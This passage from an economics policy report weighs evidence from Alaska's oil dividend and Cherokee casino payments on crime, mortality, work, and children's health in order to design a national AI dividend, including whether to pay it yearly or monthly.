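where *s* is the household's dividends as a share of its yearly spending and *m* is the fraction of the dividends that it spends as soon as they arrive, within one quarter, instead of spreading them over the year. The loss is the percentage cut in total spending that would leave the household equally badly off. The table applies the formula to a household that spends $60,000 a year.

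| Dividends per year | Share of spending | Yearly loss if it spends everything in one quarter | Yearly loss if it spends a quarter of the money that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 2% | $72 | $5 |
| $3,000 | 5% | $450 | $28 |
| $6,000 | 10% | $1,800 | $113 |
| $12,000 | 20% | $7,200 | $450 |

The formula is approximate and somewhat overstates the largest losses, but it squares the dividend's share of spending, so doubling the dividend quadruples the loss. Kueng found that Alaskans' actual losses were below 0.1 percent of their wealth, because the people who spent the money fastest were those for whom it mattered least. A yearly payment therefore does little harm when the dividend is the size of Alaska's. If AI dividends covered a fifth of a family's budget, the case for paying more often would be much stronger.

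### Crime in the weeks after the payment

Watson and colleagues studied police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, from 2000 to 2016. They compared the days after each payment with similar days when no dividend had arrived, adjusting for the weather, the day of the week, holidays and other paydays. The payment date varied from year to year, which helped them separate the payment's effect from that of ordinary events at the start of a month.

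Substance-abuse incidents, which include drunk driving, disorderly conduct and drug possession, rose by 14 percent the day after the payment and stayed about 10 percent above normal over the next four weeks. Anchorage police normally recorded about 44 of these incidents a day, so the first day's increase was about six. Property crime fell by 8 percent over the four weeks, and violent crime did not change.

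Police did not make more traffic stops or write more parking tickets on the day after the payment, which suggests that the rise in recorded incidents was real and not just the result of police sending out more patrols because they expected trouble.

The changes are small over a full year. The dividend raised substance-abuse incidents by about 1 percent and lowered property crime by 0.6 percent, according to *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), a summary from ISER, the University of Alaska institute where the three economists worked. They put the net cost at no more than 1.8 percent of the 2016 dividend, or about $18 per person.

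The economists also found that substance-abuse incidents rose more after larger payments, while property crime fell about as much after small payments as after large ones. They suggested that spreading the money over the year might therefore help. Twelve small payments might each reduce theft as much as one large payment does, without causing as much drunkenness.

That may be right, but the study cannot show it. The smallest dividend in the data was worth about $900 in 2016 money, so nobody in Anchorage received anything like a monthly payment of $86. If the harm is proportional to the amount, twelve small payments will cause as much harm in total as one large payment. Thefts may also fall only when people receive enough to pay off an urgent debt.

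Monthly payments have payday effects too. In a draft of their study, Watson and colleagues compared the dividend with food stamps, which Alaska issues on the first of each month. A 1 percent increase in food stamps raised substance-abuse incidents about three times as much as a 1 percent increase in the dividend. People who receive food stamps are poorer than the average Alaskan, so the difference may depend more on who gets the money than on how often they get it.

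### Injury and death

The most serious worry about a large payment is that it could kill people. William Evans and Timothy Moore studied deaths in Alaska from 2000 to 2006. According to Watson and colleagues' summary, deaths rose in the first week after the dividend and fell in the third, and over four weeks the changes roughly canceled out. One possible reason is that some very ill people died a little sooner. But when Evans and Moore compared urban Alaska with cities elsewhere that had similar temperatures or incomes, they found a substantial net increase. Their headline estimate was a 13 percent rise in deaths among urban Alaskans.

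The payment dates in those years make the week-by-week pattern hard to interpret. From 2001 to 2005, the state mailed about a quarter of the dividends a week after the first direct deposits. In 2006, about 60 percent of people with direct deposit had to wait two more weeks. So for many recipients, the second or third week after "the payment" was the first week after they were paid.

*Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* (Steedle, Pickett and colleagues, 2026) used later and more detailed data, covering 36,556 serious injuries and 43,170 deaths among Alaskans from 2009 to 2019. The study used an interrupted time series, a method that uses the weeks before an event to predict what would have happened without it. For each outcome, the researchers fitted a model to the 30 days before the payment, accounting for the day of the week, the year, any trend and the numbers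 on the preceding days. They then used the model to simulate payment day and the following week 1,000 times. If the payment increased injuries or deaths, the real numbers should have been higher than nearly all the simulated ones.

Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly on payment day or over the next week or month. On payment day, the state had an estimated 0.02 fewer serious injuries and 0.11 more deaths than expected, both well within the range of chance. The result was the same for Anchorage and Fairbanks alone, and for deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide, which drinking or extra driving would affect most.

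A study may find no effect because it is too weak to detect one, so Steedle and colleagues tested their method on New Year's Day and the Fourth of July, when injuries are known to increase. It detected the rise in both injuries and deaths. But Alaska has only about 11 deaths on a normal day, and the study covers 11 payment days. By a rough calculation, chance alone could move the average for any one day by nearly 20 percent in either direction. The study is good evidence that payments don't raise deaths as much as those holidays do, but it could have missed a rise of a few percent.

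The method also assumes that nothing else changes in early October. An early snowfall could cause crashes unrelated to the dividend, although it would have to come in the same week in several years to affect the result much. The injury records leave out anyone who did not need hospital care, and there was too little data to study poorer Alaskans separately. The findings are compatible with the Anchorage police reports, since someone can be arrested for being drunk without needing hospital care.

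The evidence from the Eastern Band is more worrying. In 2011 Tim Bruckner and two colleagues published *Positive income shocks and accidental deaths among Cherokee Indians*, which compared months that had a large casino payment with other months. The risk of accidental death was about 2.6 times the expected level in the payment months. The researchers thought extra driving was one likely reason, because people traveled more when they had money to spend.

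The tribe is small, so the estimate is based on few deaths, and the true increase could be much smaller or larger. But its payments might be more dangerous than Alaska's because each adult received more money at once and many lived in a rural area where shopping or going out meant a long drive. If the size of the payments is the reason, a large AI dividend paid once or twice a year could resemble the Cherokee payments more than the Alaskan ones.

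### Holding children's shares until they grow up

Alaska lets parents spend a child's dividend as soon as it arrives. Recipients can put up to half of a dividend into a state college savings plan, but Guettabi found no research on whether this option has helped anyone's education.

Tribes have less freedom because the *Indian Gaming Regulatory Act* requires any tribe that makes per-capita payments to protect the shares of its minors. The tribe may release a child's money to the parents only as needed for the child's health, education or welfare, under a plan that the Secretary of the Interior has approved. Many tribes keep the money in trust until the child grows up, so a young person can receive many years of payments at once.

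The Eastern Band originally paid out the whole balance at 18 to members who had finished high school, and at 21 to those who had not. As the casino prospered, the balances became very large for people that age, such as the $105,000 due to the young man Lapowsky described. The tribe later divided the money into installments at 18, 21 and 25, so someone who wasted the first on a car still had two left and was older when they came. Since April 2026, members have instead been able to request a withdrawal each year from age 18, which gives them more choice but also lets them take money out sooner.

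The diploma requirement, which now applies only to members aged 18 or 19, gives students a strong reason to finish school. A student who drops out with $100,000 in the trust has to wait for the money but does not lose it. It is hard to know how many students stay in school because of the rule, since it covers every Cherokee teenager and the casino raised their families' incomes at the same time.

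Some indirect evidence suggests that the large payouts did not ruin most of the people who received them. Jane Costello's team began studying Cherokee children in 1993, three years before the payments started, when the children were 9, 11 or 13. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programs, reports that the children had fewer psychiatric disorders as young adults, especially alcohol and cannabis problems, and that the youngest group benefited most. The youngest children had about six years of payments in trust by 18, and the oldest only about two. If large sums at 18 commonly led to addiction, the youngest group should have done worst.

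But those children had also lived longer in families with more money, which may have helped them more than the payouts hurt them. Their balances were also small by later standards. Six years of payments at $5,000 a year come to $30,000 before tax and investment gains, so the study provides little evidence about what happens to an 18-year-old who receives $100,000.

A trust for an AI dividend would start out much smaller than that. If the government invested $1,029 a year for each child and earned 5 percent above inflation, the child would have about $29,000 in today's money at 18. That could pay for some training or a deposit on an apartment. If the government invested $20,000 a year instead, the balance would be more than $560,000, and few people would want to give every 18-year-old that much at once.

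The trust also leaves families with less money while the children are young. Parents with two children would give up $2,058 a year, which might otherwise pay for food or a warmer home. Unlike richer parents, poorer parents could not replace that money from savings. Alaska's approach therefore seems better for a small dividend. As payments grow, a designer could pay parents a fixed amount for each child and put the rest in a trust that pays out in stages.

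### One check or twelve

The best argument for a yearly check is that some bills are large, such as Allyssa Canoy's $2,600 delivery of heating fuel. If the state had paid her family's $3,000 in dividends at $250 a month, she would have had to save every payment for more than ten months to cover that bill. Many people find it hard to leave savings alone for that long, and with a yearly payment they don't have to.

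A yearly payment is also simpler to run. The state checks eligibility once and knows the total before it pays anyone. With monthly payments, the government would have to track who dies or leaves the country during the year. Monthly payments would also be awkward under the Sanders bill, because the government would not know the year's total until the year ended and would have to correct later payments.

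Monthly payments are better than Alaska's annual October dividend for covering rent and food, which people have to pay for all year. They also suit people with no savings, who would otherwise have to borrow against the dividend at high interest. Since 1989, Alaska has barred recipients from pledging future dividends as security for a loan. This protects them from bad deals, but it also means that someone who loses a job in March cannot easily use the October payment to get through the spring.

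At around $1,000 a person, either schedule would probably work. Alaska's yearly payment has not caused a detectable rise in deaths, its effect on crime is small, and the households that spend it fastest can mostly afford to. This evidence offers little reassurance about a dividend of $10,000 or $20,000, which people would need for ordinary living costs. Paying that once a year would leave many families short of money by the summer, and the Cherokee deaths are a reason for caution about large sums.

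The government could also let people choose, paying monthly unless someone asked to let the money build up until a particular date, such as the start of winter or the school year. The Eastern Band does the reverse, making a large payment twice a year and offering monthly advances to those who want them. The default matters because many people will never change it, and monthly payments seem safer once the sums are large. If the government kept a yearly payment, it could pay people in different months, perhaps by birthday, so that a whole city did not receive its money on the same day.

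A trial could test the schedules before the government committed to one. Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2024) used a suitable design in Compton, California, where 695 low-income households received about $500 a month for two years. Half of them, chosen at random, were paid twice a month. The others were paid every quarter and received about $1,500 each time, which is close to a typical Alaska dividend. A trial for an AI dividend would also need a third group that received the full $6,000 once a year, because no household in Compton waited longer than three months between payments.

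## Predicting the effect on work

Anyone predicting what a dividend will do to total employment has to estimate both the income effect, which makes people want to work less, and the demand effect, which creates jobs where they spend the money.

Most studies of unearned money capture only the income effect, because a few hundred lottery winners scattered across a country don't spend enough to change how many people businesses hire. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reviews studies of lottery winners and of income-support experiments in the 1970s, and puts the usual estimate at about a 1 percent fall in earnings for each 10 percent rise in unearned income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* reports on a recent American trial that paid 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Their labor market participation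 fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to that of 2,000 people who got $50 a month.

Alaska pays nearly everyone, so both effects should appear there, but researchers have to look to other states for a comparison.

### Building a synthetic Alaska

Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states used to estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend. Suppose 64 percent of Alaskans have jobs, compared with 60 percent of people in one state and 70 percent in another. Giving the first state 60 percent of the weight and the second 40 percent produces an average of 64 percent, the same as Alaska's.

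The real calculation matched several characteristics at once. Using a monthly federal household survey, Jones and Marinescu recorded each state's average employment rate from 1977 to 1981, along with the age, sex, education and industries of its people. They then looked for the state weights that made this sum as small as possible:

Σ *v* × (Alaska's value − weighted average of the other states)²

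The sum runs over all the characteristics, and *v* is the importance of each one. They set *v* by regressing employment on the characteristics and giving more importance to those that predicted it strongly. The states' weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. The result for employment was a mixture of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Its employment rate before the dividend was 63.9 percent, the same as Alaska's.

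They kept the weights fixed and compared the real Alaska with the synthetic one from 1982 to 2014. The average gap between the two is the estimated effect of the dividend.

Some gap would appear by chance even if the dividend had no effect. To find out how large such gaps tend to be, Jones and Marinescu repeated the procedure 1,836 times with different states and starting years, nearly all without a new dividend. If most of these placebo tests produce a bigger gap than Alaska's, the Alaskan gap is probably noise.

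### Steady employment and more part-time work

Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points above synthetic Alaska's, and about 94 percent of the placebo gaps were larger. The share of the population working part time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17 percent over its earlier level. Only 2 percent of the placebo gaps were that large.

Some people may have stopped working despite the employment result, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. In a state with 500,000 people aged 16 or older, those limits would mean 15,000 fewer people with jobs or 16,500 more.

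If total employment held steady while part-time work rose, some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs. If each of them went from 40 hours a week to 20, total hours worked in Alaska would fall by about 1.5 percent. Married women seem to account for most of the change. Their part-time rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, while the increase among men was small enough to be due to chance.

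However, the part-time finding is less secure than the employment finding. When Jones and Marinescu used the same state weights for both outcomes, employment was 3.2 points higher in Alaska and part-time work was 1.1 points higher, which would mean that full-time work also increased. When they compared Alaska only with Washington State, the part-time effect nearly disappeared.

In a 2017 survey of Alaskans that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55 percent said the dividend had no effect on work, 21 percent said it had a positive effect and 16 percent said it had a negative effect.

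### Adding up the two effects

Jones and Marinescu also used earlier research to predict the size of each effect. For the income effect, they used a study of Swedish lotteries in which winning $140,000 lowered employment by 2 percentage points. The average Alaskan household collected $3,962 a year in dividends. Over a 79-year life, at 3 percent interest, those payments have a present value of about $119,000. That is 85 percent of $140,000, so the predicted fall in employment is 85 percent of 2 points, or 1.7 points.

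For the demand effect, they started from an average dividend of $1,495 per person in 2010 dollars. They assumed that people spend half of it, that 69 percent of the spending stays in Alaska and that every extra $100,000 of local spending supports 1.9 jobs:

$1,495 × 0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 0.010 jobs per person

That would raise the employment rate by 1.0 point. A second method, based on how local economies respond when residents' stock market wealth changes, produced the same estimate. The two effects together imply a fall of 0.7 points, somewhat below the main estimate of a 0.1-point rise.

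The prediction depends heavily on how much of the payment people spend. Jones and Marinescu got their figure of one-half by doubling Kueng's estimate of 25 cents per dollar to allow for larger purchases. But Kueng's estimate covered only the first three months after the payment, and over many years most households spend most of what they receive. The table shows the prediction for different amounts of spending.

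| Share of the dividend spent | Income effect | Demand effect | Net change in employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −1.2 points |
| 50% | −1.7 points | +1.0 point | −0.7 points |
| 75% | −1.7 points | +1.5 points | −0.2 points |
| 100% | −1.7 points | +2.0 points | +0.3 points |

The income effect may also be too large, because it assumes that every adult receives a whole lifetime of dividends. A 40-year-old with 39 years left to live would expect about $90,000 in dividends, which implies a fall of 1.3 points.

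Every net figure in the table lies within the confidence interval for the real estimate, and so does the 1.7-point fall that would happen with no demand effect. The statewide result is therefore consistent with extra spending having made up for the income effect, but it is not precise enough to confirm that it did.

### Canneries and restaurants

The dividend may lead some workers to want shorter hours, whether they work at a restaurant or at a cannery that sells its fish outside Alaska. But the restaurant also gains customers, because Alaskans have more to spend, and the cannery does not. If the demand effect is real, employment should fall less or rise more at businesses like the restaurant.

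Jones and Marinescu found this pattern. In tradable industries, which sell to customers elsewhere, employment was 4.8 percentage points lower than in synthetic Alaska. In nontradable industries, which depend on local customers, it was 0.2 points higher. Part-time work rose by 1.5 points in tradable industries and fell by 0.7 points in nontradable industries, although either change could be due to chance.

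The synthetic Alaska matched the real state poorly on tradable employment. Before the dividend began, the two rates typically differed by 6.0 points, more than the estimated effect of the dividend. A slump in an export industry such as timber could also have produced the same pattern, even without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu call this evidence only suggestive.

Wages might be a better test. If people want to work less while employers want more workers, both changes should push wages up. But Jones and Marinescu could not find a mixture of states whose wages matched Alaska's closely enough to check.

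### Comparing Alaskans with each other

Children receive the dividend too, so a couple with three children collects five dividends and a couple with none collects two. In 2018 Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn used such differences to estimate how the dividend affects work. They found that a 10 percent larger dividend went with about 1 percent less work among both men and women.

Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, doubt this comparison because family size can affect work for other reasons. A parent of three may work less to look after the children, not because of the extra checks. The survey Feinberg and Kuehn used also could not show which family members had received a dividend.

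Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss the demand effect. If dividend spending creates jobs in Anchorage, the large family and the childless couple can both apply for them. Subtracting one household's work from the other's cancels out the new jobs and leaves only the income effect. So Feinberg and Kuehn could find that larger payments reduce work even if total employment in the state did not change.

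Bibler and colleagues instead studied citizens aged 20 to 55 in the months around the payment, from 1994 to 2017. They examined whether work changed more after the payment in years when the dividend was large. Simply comparing September with November would be misleading because Alaska's job market is very seasonal, with about 15 percent more jobs in July than in January.

For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked about 1.26 fewer hours a week over the next five months, or roughly 27 hours in all. Women with a child aged five or younger cut back by more than two hours a week. Women overall were no less likely to have a job. Men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have one in the months up to December, and their hours did not change significantly. When Bibler and colleagues ran the same test in every other state, none showed as large a fall in women's hours or as large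 a rise in men's employment.

The rise in men's employment is probably the best direct evidence of a demand effect, because the income effect should lower it. The cash may also have helped some men pay to get to work.

For men and women combined, Bibler and colleagues estimated that an extra $1,000 reduced hours worked by 1.9 percent for about five months, or 0.8 percent over a full year. An earlier version of the study, Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2019), put the yearly reduction at only 0.2 percent, so the combined effect is quite uncertain.

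Hours can fall while employment holds steady, because a woman who cuts her week from 35 hours to 33 still counts as employed. If 15 women each work two hours less a week and a restaurant hires one man for 20 hours, one more person has a job but total work falls by ten hours. The period studied also matters. Bibler and colleagues compared large dividends with small ones over a few months, while Jones and Marinescu estimated the effect of having a dividend at all, averaged over 33 years.

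### Doubts about the synthetic Alaska

Synthetic control works best with a long record from before the policy, but the survey has separate figures for Alaska only from 1977. With so few years to match and so many states to choose from, a good match can be luck. Suppose Alaska's employment rate is normally 64 percent and every other state's is normally 60 percent, but a few of those states happen to reach 64 percent in the year before the dividend. A synthetic Alaska built from those few states would match the real one that year, then fall back to 60 percent. The dividend would appear to have raised employment by 4 points. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives a similar example.

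Jones and Marinescu tried extending the record with data from the 1960 and 1970 censuses. The match was worse, but the estimated effect on employment became positive, so they probably didn't miss a large fall in employment because the original record was short.

The years just before the dividend were also unusual. Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline ended in 1977, and in 1980 the state repealed its income tax, which had taken between 3 and 14.5 percent of people's income. Workers who keep more of their pay may choose to work more. If the repeal raised employment while the dividend lowered it, the dividend could appear to have no effect.

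To check for this, Jones and Marinescu ran their analysis as if the policy had begun in 1980, using only data from before 1982. They found no effect on employment or part-time work. This is somewhat reassuring, but two years may not be long enough for people to respond to a tax cut by changing careers or moving to Alaska.

Oil also complicates the comparison. When Jones and Marinescu matched states partly on the size of their oil industries, the employment estimate rose and the part-time effect moved closer to zero.

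Pickett and colleagues tested how much the results of synthetic control depend on technical choices that many researchers treat as unimportant. They simulated states based on real part-time employment data, gave the simulated Alaska a known increase of about 1.7 points, and checked how closely different versions of the method estimated it.

One such choice is how to set the importance weights, *v*. Pickett and colleagues compared three common versions of the method and advise researchers against the one Jones and Marinescu describe using, which takes *v* from regressions. That version had the largest errors whenever the three differed noticeably.

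Researchers also choose which category to leave out. The shares of people with different levels of education add up to 100 percent, so researchers usually drop one level. Which level they drop doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression, but it changes the coefficients that determine *v*. In one example, the importance of an unrelated characteristic was 25 percent with one category left out and 46 percent with another left out.

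In the simulations that most resembled real states, this choice alone could make the estimates vary by 55 percent of the part-time rate's standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation. That standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points in real states, so a typical shift would be about 0.9 points, half of the part-time increase that Jones and Marinescu reported.

A close match before the policy is not a reliable guide either. Of nine versions that Pickett and colleagues ranked, the one with the closest match had the smallest error most often, but it also had the largest error surprisingly often. Jones and Marinescu had focused on employment and part-time work because those outcomes matched well.

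The simulations do not show whether the real Alaskan estimates are too high or too low. But none of Jones and Marinescu's alternative estimates for the whole population showed a clear fall in employment, while several showed a much smaller increase in part-time work than the main estimate did. A designer can therefore trust the employment result more than the part-time result.

### Using changes in the size of the dividend

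The dividend launched only once, in 1982, but its size changes every year. *Control VAR* (Pala, 2026) used more than thirty payments to estimate the effects of a larger-than-expected dividend.

Alaskan data alone would overstate how much the dividend reduces employment. The largest dividends followed strong years in the stock market, which came shortly before the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Alaska, an extra $1,000 per person seemed to lower the employment rate by 0.29 percentage points after a year, but employment also fell by 0.14 points in the comparison states, which paid no dividend.

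Pala therefore subtracted a weighted average of the six states in Jones and Marinescu's synthetic Alaska from Alaska's own figures. Pala then used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several variables from their recent values, to predict each dividend from past dividends, the price of oil and Alaska's economic conditions. Pala treated the part of each dividend that the equations didn't predict as a surprise, and tracked how the gap between Alaska and the other states changed over the following months.

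A year after an extra $1,000 (in 2024 dollars), Alaska's employment rate had fallen by 0.08 percentage points, with a 90 percent band from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.10. Jobs in leisure and hospitality, where much of the extra spending should go, had risen by 1.16 percent. The table gives the main results through December 2019.

| Outcome | After one year | After two years | 90 percent band at two years |
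|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.08 points | −0.16 points | −0.42 to 0.14 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.01 points | +0.03 points | −0.26 to 0.27 |
| Labor force participation | −0.15 points | −0.25 points | −0.45 to −0.01 |
| All payroll jobs | +0.42% | +0.77% | 0.10 to 1.70 |
| Leisure and hospitality jobs | +1.16% | +1.71% | 0.53 to 2.76 |
| Retail jobs | +0.21% | +0.37% | −1.06 to 1.66 |

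The number of jobs can rise without the employment rate rising, because some people take second jobs and some workers come from outside the state.

The fall in participation, the share of people who are working or looking for work, would fit an income effect, but it is less robust. It almost disappears when Pala gives the six states equal weight. It also depends on how Pala removes Alaska's seasonal pattern, and it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for imperfect state weights. The rise in leisure and hospitality jobs holds up under these checks.

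A surprise of $1,000 is much smaller than the total that Alaskans expect to receive over their lifetimes, so we can't learn much from this method about the income effect of a permanent dividend. The Swedish lottery estimate implies that one extra $1,000 per person would lower employment by only about 0.04 points. Alaska's formula averages five years of income, so a large dividend usually leads to more large ones. But even five extra payments of $1,000 would lower employment by only about 0.2 points, and Pala's band is too wide to rule out a drop of that size.

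Over the 33 years in Jones and Marinescu's comparison, Alaska could have diverged from the other states for reasons unrelated to the dividend, such as the decline of its oil production. Their method would count any such divergence as part of the dividend's effect. A statistical test did not rule out this divergence for any of the outcomes Pala studied. Pala reduces the problem by looking at monthly changes after each payment instead of the long-run gap.

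### Work in tribes with casinos

The Eastern Band's payments are much larger than Alaska's, so the income effect should be easier to see. But *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) found no effect on labor supply, according to Jones and Marinescu and to Bibler and colleagues.

The Cherokee study may have been too small to detect a fall in employment. In the early years, two Cherokee parents together received roughly $9,000 a year. Forty years of such payments would be worth about $208,000 as a lump sum at 3 percent interest, and the Swedish lottery estimate would then predict a 3-percentage-point fall in employment. The study included 350 Cherokee children, so a fall of that size would mean at most about 20 fewer parents working. The casino was also hiring, so a parent who would otherwise have quit because of the payments might have found a better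 job there. Tribal members may have had better access to those jobs than their neighbors did.

Research on more tribes shows how much the jobs mattered. *Place Based Economic Development and Tribal Casinos* (Akee, Jones and Simeonova, 2025) linked records of individual workers with those of their employers and found that American Indians moved into casino-related work both from unemployment and from places without casinos. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, casinos raised American Indians' wages and lowered unemployment among nearby people of all races in industries such as hotels and restaurants, compared with reservation areas in the same state that had no casino.

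*Place-Based Economic Development and Long-Run Firm Employment and Sales* (Aguilar, Akee and Mykerezi, 2024) found that firms on reservations before a casino opened also had higher employment two to five years after the opening. The gains extended beyond entertainment, hotels and restaurants.

These findings do not isolate the effect of cash payments. A reservation's grocery store might hire more people because casino workers are spending their wages, because members are spending their payments, or because the tribe is building houses. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that labor force participation among American Indian women on reservations rose by about 7 percent in the two decades after the 1988 gaming law, compared with 3 percent for the country as a whole. But the reservation figure includes reservations with no casino and tribes that paid their members nothing.

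A better test would compare tribes that have similar casinos but different payments. The secrecy around payments makes that difficult. The tribal evidence is also a limited guide to designing an AI dividend, because a casino brings jobs to the people who share its profits, while AI may take jobs away.

### Demand in a national program

After inflation, a $1,029 AI dividend would be worth roughly half as much as the average Alaskan dividend in Jones and Marinescu's study. If their predicted income effect were also halved, employment would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, or around two million Americans. Whether extra spending would offset this depends partly on where the money comes from.

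Alaska's dividends come mostly from investments outside the state, so they bring new spending into the local economy. A national AI dividend would come largely from American companies. If those companies cut investment to pay it, there would be fewer jobs building data centers and more in restaurants. If the government taxed other Americans to pay it, those taxpayers would have less to spend. Jones and Marinescu warn that their results apply most closely to small payments from natural-resource income, and that a tax could itself discourage work or investment.

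The Federal Reserve could also offset the demand effect of a national dividend. If unemployment were already low and the dividend pushed up prices, the Fed would probably raise interest rates, which would reduce hiring elsewhere. It has little reason to react to Alaska's dividend because the state's economy is so small.

On the other hand, less of the money from a national dividend would leave the economy than in Alaska's case. An Alaskan who buys furniture made in North Carolina creates few jobs in Alaska but still creates some in the United States. The demand effect would also be stronger in a recession, when businesses can hire unemployed people without competing for staff. In ordinary times, it would be safer to plan for some fall in employment than to assume that spending will cancel it out.

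## Predicting the effect on health and children

The best evidence on how a dividend affects children comes from the Great Smoky Mountains Study. Jane Costello's team had begun this study of children's mental health in western North Carolina before the Eastern Band opened its casino.

### How the study separates the money from other changes

The study's 1,420 children, aged 9, 11 and 13 at the start, came from 11 counties. The team recruited about 350 of the 450 Cherokee children of those ages in the area, and chose the other 1,070, who were mostly white, from a school population of about 20,000. It picked extra children who seemed at high risk of mental illness, to have enough cases to study, and gave these children less weight in the averages. Interviewers questioned each child and a parent separately every year until the child was 16, then questioned only the child at 19, 21, 25 and 30.

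Before the payments, the Cherokee households had an average income of $22,781, about $13,000 less than the other households. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the payments raised their average income by about $3,500 a year, or 15 percent. This estimate includes only the parents' payments, because the tribe put the children's shares in trust.

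Any improvement in Cherokee children's behavior after the casino opened might have come from getting older, or from changes in schools or the local economy that helped everyone, rather than from the money. Akee and colleagues therefore compared Cherokee children with neighbors who lived through the same years without payments, and at the same time compared younger children with older ones. By age 16, the youngest Cherokee group had spent four years in families that received payments, and the middle group had spent two. The oldest group's families received no payments until the children were 17.

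Suppose the youngest Cherokee children average 3 symptoms at 16 and the oldest group averaged 5 at the same age, a difference of 2. If the youngest neighbors also average half a symptom fewer than the oldest neighbors did, something else was probably improving behavior across the region. That leaves a difference of only 1.5 symptoms to attribute to the payments.

This method can still go wrong if something besides the money, most obviously casino jobs or better tribal services, reached only Cherokee families at the same time. Akee and colleagues report that parents' employment did not change and that federal funding for the tribe did not rise. They also found little sign of new tribal health or education programs before the early 2000s, when even the youngest children had passed 16. Cherokee children who lived off the reservation improved about as much as those on it. These are good answers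 for the results up to age 16, but they do not cover results at later ages.

### Behavior in families that left poverty

Poor children have more mental health problems than other children, but poverty may not be the cause, since mental illness can also make a family poor. *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (2003), by Costello and three colleagues, used the casino payments to test whether poverty was the cause, because Cherokee families received the money whether or not their members were well.

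*The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* (Gibson, Hearty and Craig, 2020) reports that among children whose families rose out of poverty, the average number of psychiatric symptoms fell from 4.28 to 2.90, about the level of children who had never been poor. Symptoms stayed high among Cherokee children whose families remained poor, according to *Cash transfer programs and young people's mental health*. The improvement was in defiance and serious rule-breaking, while anxiety and depression did not change. In Science News' *Poor Relations*, Costello said that parents who left poverty were better able to supervise their children.

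Only 14 percent of the families left poverty, while 53 percent stayed poor and 32 percent had never been poor, according to *The Great Smoky Mountains Casino-Dividend Natural Experiment*. The 14 percent amounts to about 50 of the 350 Cherokee children in the sample.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the families who stayed poor received the payments too. Whether a family crossed the poverty line depended on how far below it they started and perhaps on whether a parent found a better job. The payments may help children only when they are enough to end a family's worst money problems, or the families that escaped poverty may have been doing better for other reasons.

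### School and crime

In their 2010 paper, Akee and colleagues followed the same children to age 21. They estimated the effect of an extra $4,000 a year on children whose families had been poor before the payments and on the other children. The table gives their education results, as Gibson and colleagues summarize them.

| Outcome | Children poor before the payments | Other children |
|---|---|---|
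| Schooling completed by 21 | 1.1 years more | No effect |
| Chance of finishing high school by 19 | 39 percent higher | No effect |
| School attendance | 3.85 more days per quarter | No effect |

An extra year of schooling is a very large effect for $4,000 a year. The true effect could be much smaller, because two-thirds of the Cherokee families were poor at the start, leaving fewer than 80 poor children in each age group. The payments did not change how many young people had either a diploma or an equivalency certificate by 19, so some of the extra graduates would probably have earned a certificate anyway. The tribe also released trust money sooner to those who finished school, which a national dividend might not do.

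The extra money reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. At 21, recipients were 7 percent less likely to have sold drugs, although this result was only weakly significant. Arrests also fell by 11 percent among fathers and 4 percent among mothers.

### Weight gain among poorer children

The effect on body weight was worse for poor children than for others. *Does More Money Make You Fat?* (Akee, Simeonova and colleagues, 2010), an early draft of the research, found that an extra $4,000 a year for each adult in the family made some teenagers almost 4 centimeters taller for their age, but teenagers from the poorest households gained weight without growing taller. The final version (2013) found that the effect on a child's chance of obesity at 21 was 2 to 4 percent more favorable for every $5,000 of income the family had before the payments. The payments had no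 effect on accidents, allergies, headaches or eczema in childhood.

Akee, Simeonova and colleagues report in *Online Appendix for "Young Adult Obesity and Household Income"* that it made no significant difference whether the mother or the father received the money. This is a little surprising, because studies in other countries have often found that mothers spend more of any extra income on their children than fathers do.

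Evidence from other tribes is mixed. Medical News Today described a study in which children were less likely to be overweight where the local casino had more slot machines per person. The researchers could not tell whether the families' own income or the tribe's spending was responsible. In interviews that Gibson and colleagues review, members of gaming tribes said healthy food had become easier to afford, but elders also reported more unhealthy eating.

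### Personality and family life

In their 2018 paper, Akee and colleagues measured children's behavioral and emotional symptoms and three personality traits. The payments lowered behavioral symptoms by 0.23 standard deviations and emotional symptoms by 0.37. A child in the middle of the group would end up with fewer behavioral symptoms than about 59 percent of children and fewer emotional symptoms than about 64 percent.

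Children also became more conscientious, by 0.21 or 0.25 standard deviations, and more agreeable, by 0.27 or 0.37; the paper gives different figures in different passages. Neuroticism, a tendency toward distress, rose by a similar amount. Akee and colleagues do not count this as clearly good or bad, but few parents would consider it an improvement. The rise also seems at odds with the fall in emotional symptoms.

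That fall in emotional symptoms conflicts with the 2003 paper, which found no change in anxiety or depression. The 2003 paper sorted families by whether they left poverty, while the later one compared children by age and tribal membership, which better isolates the effect of the money. In the later paper, poorer children did not consistently gain more than others.

Children who started with the worst scores improved most. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, because a child interviewed in an unusually bad year will often do better later without help. The equation Akee and colleagues describe does not appear to account for this.

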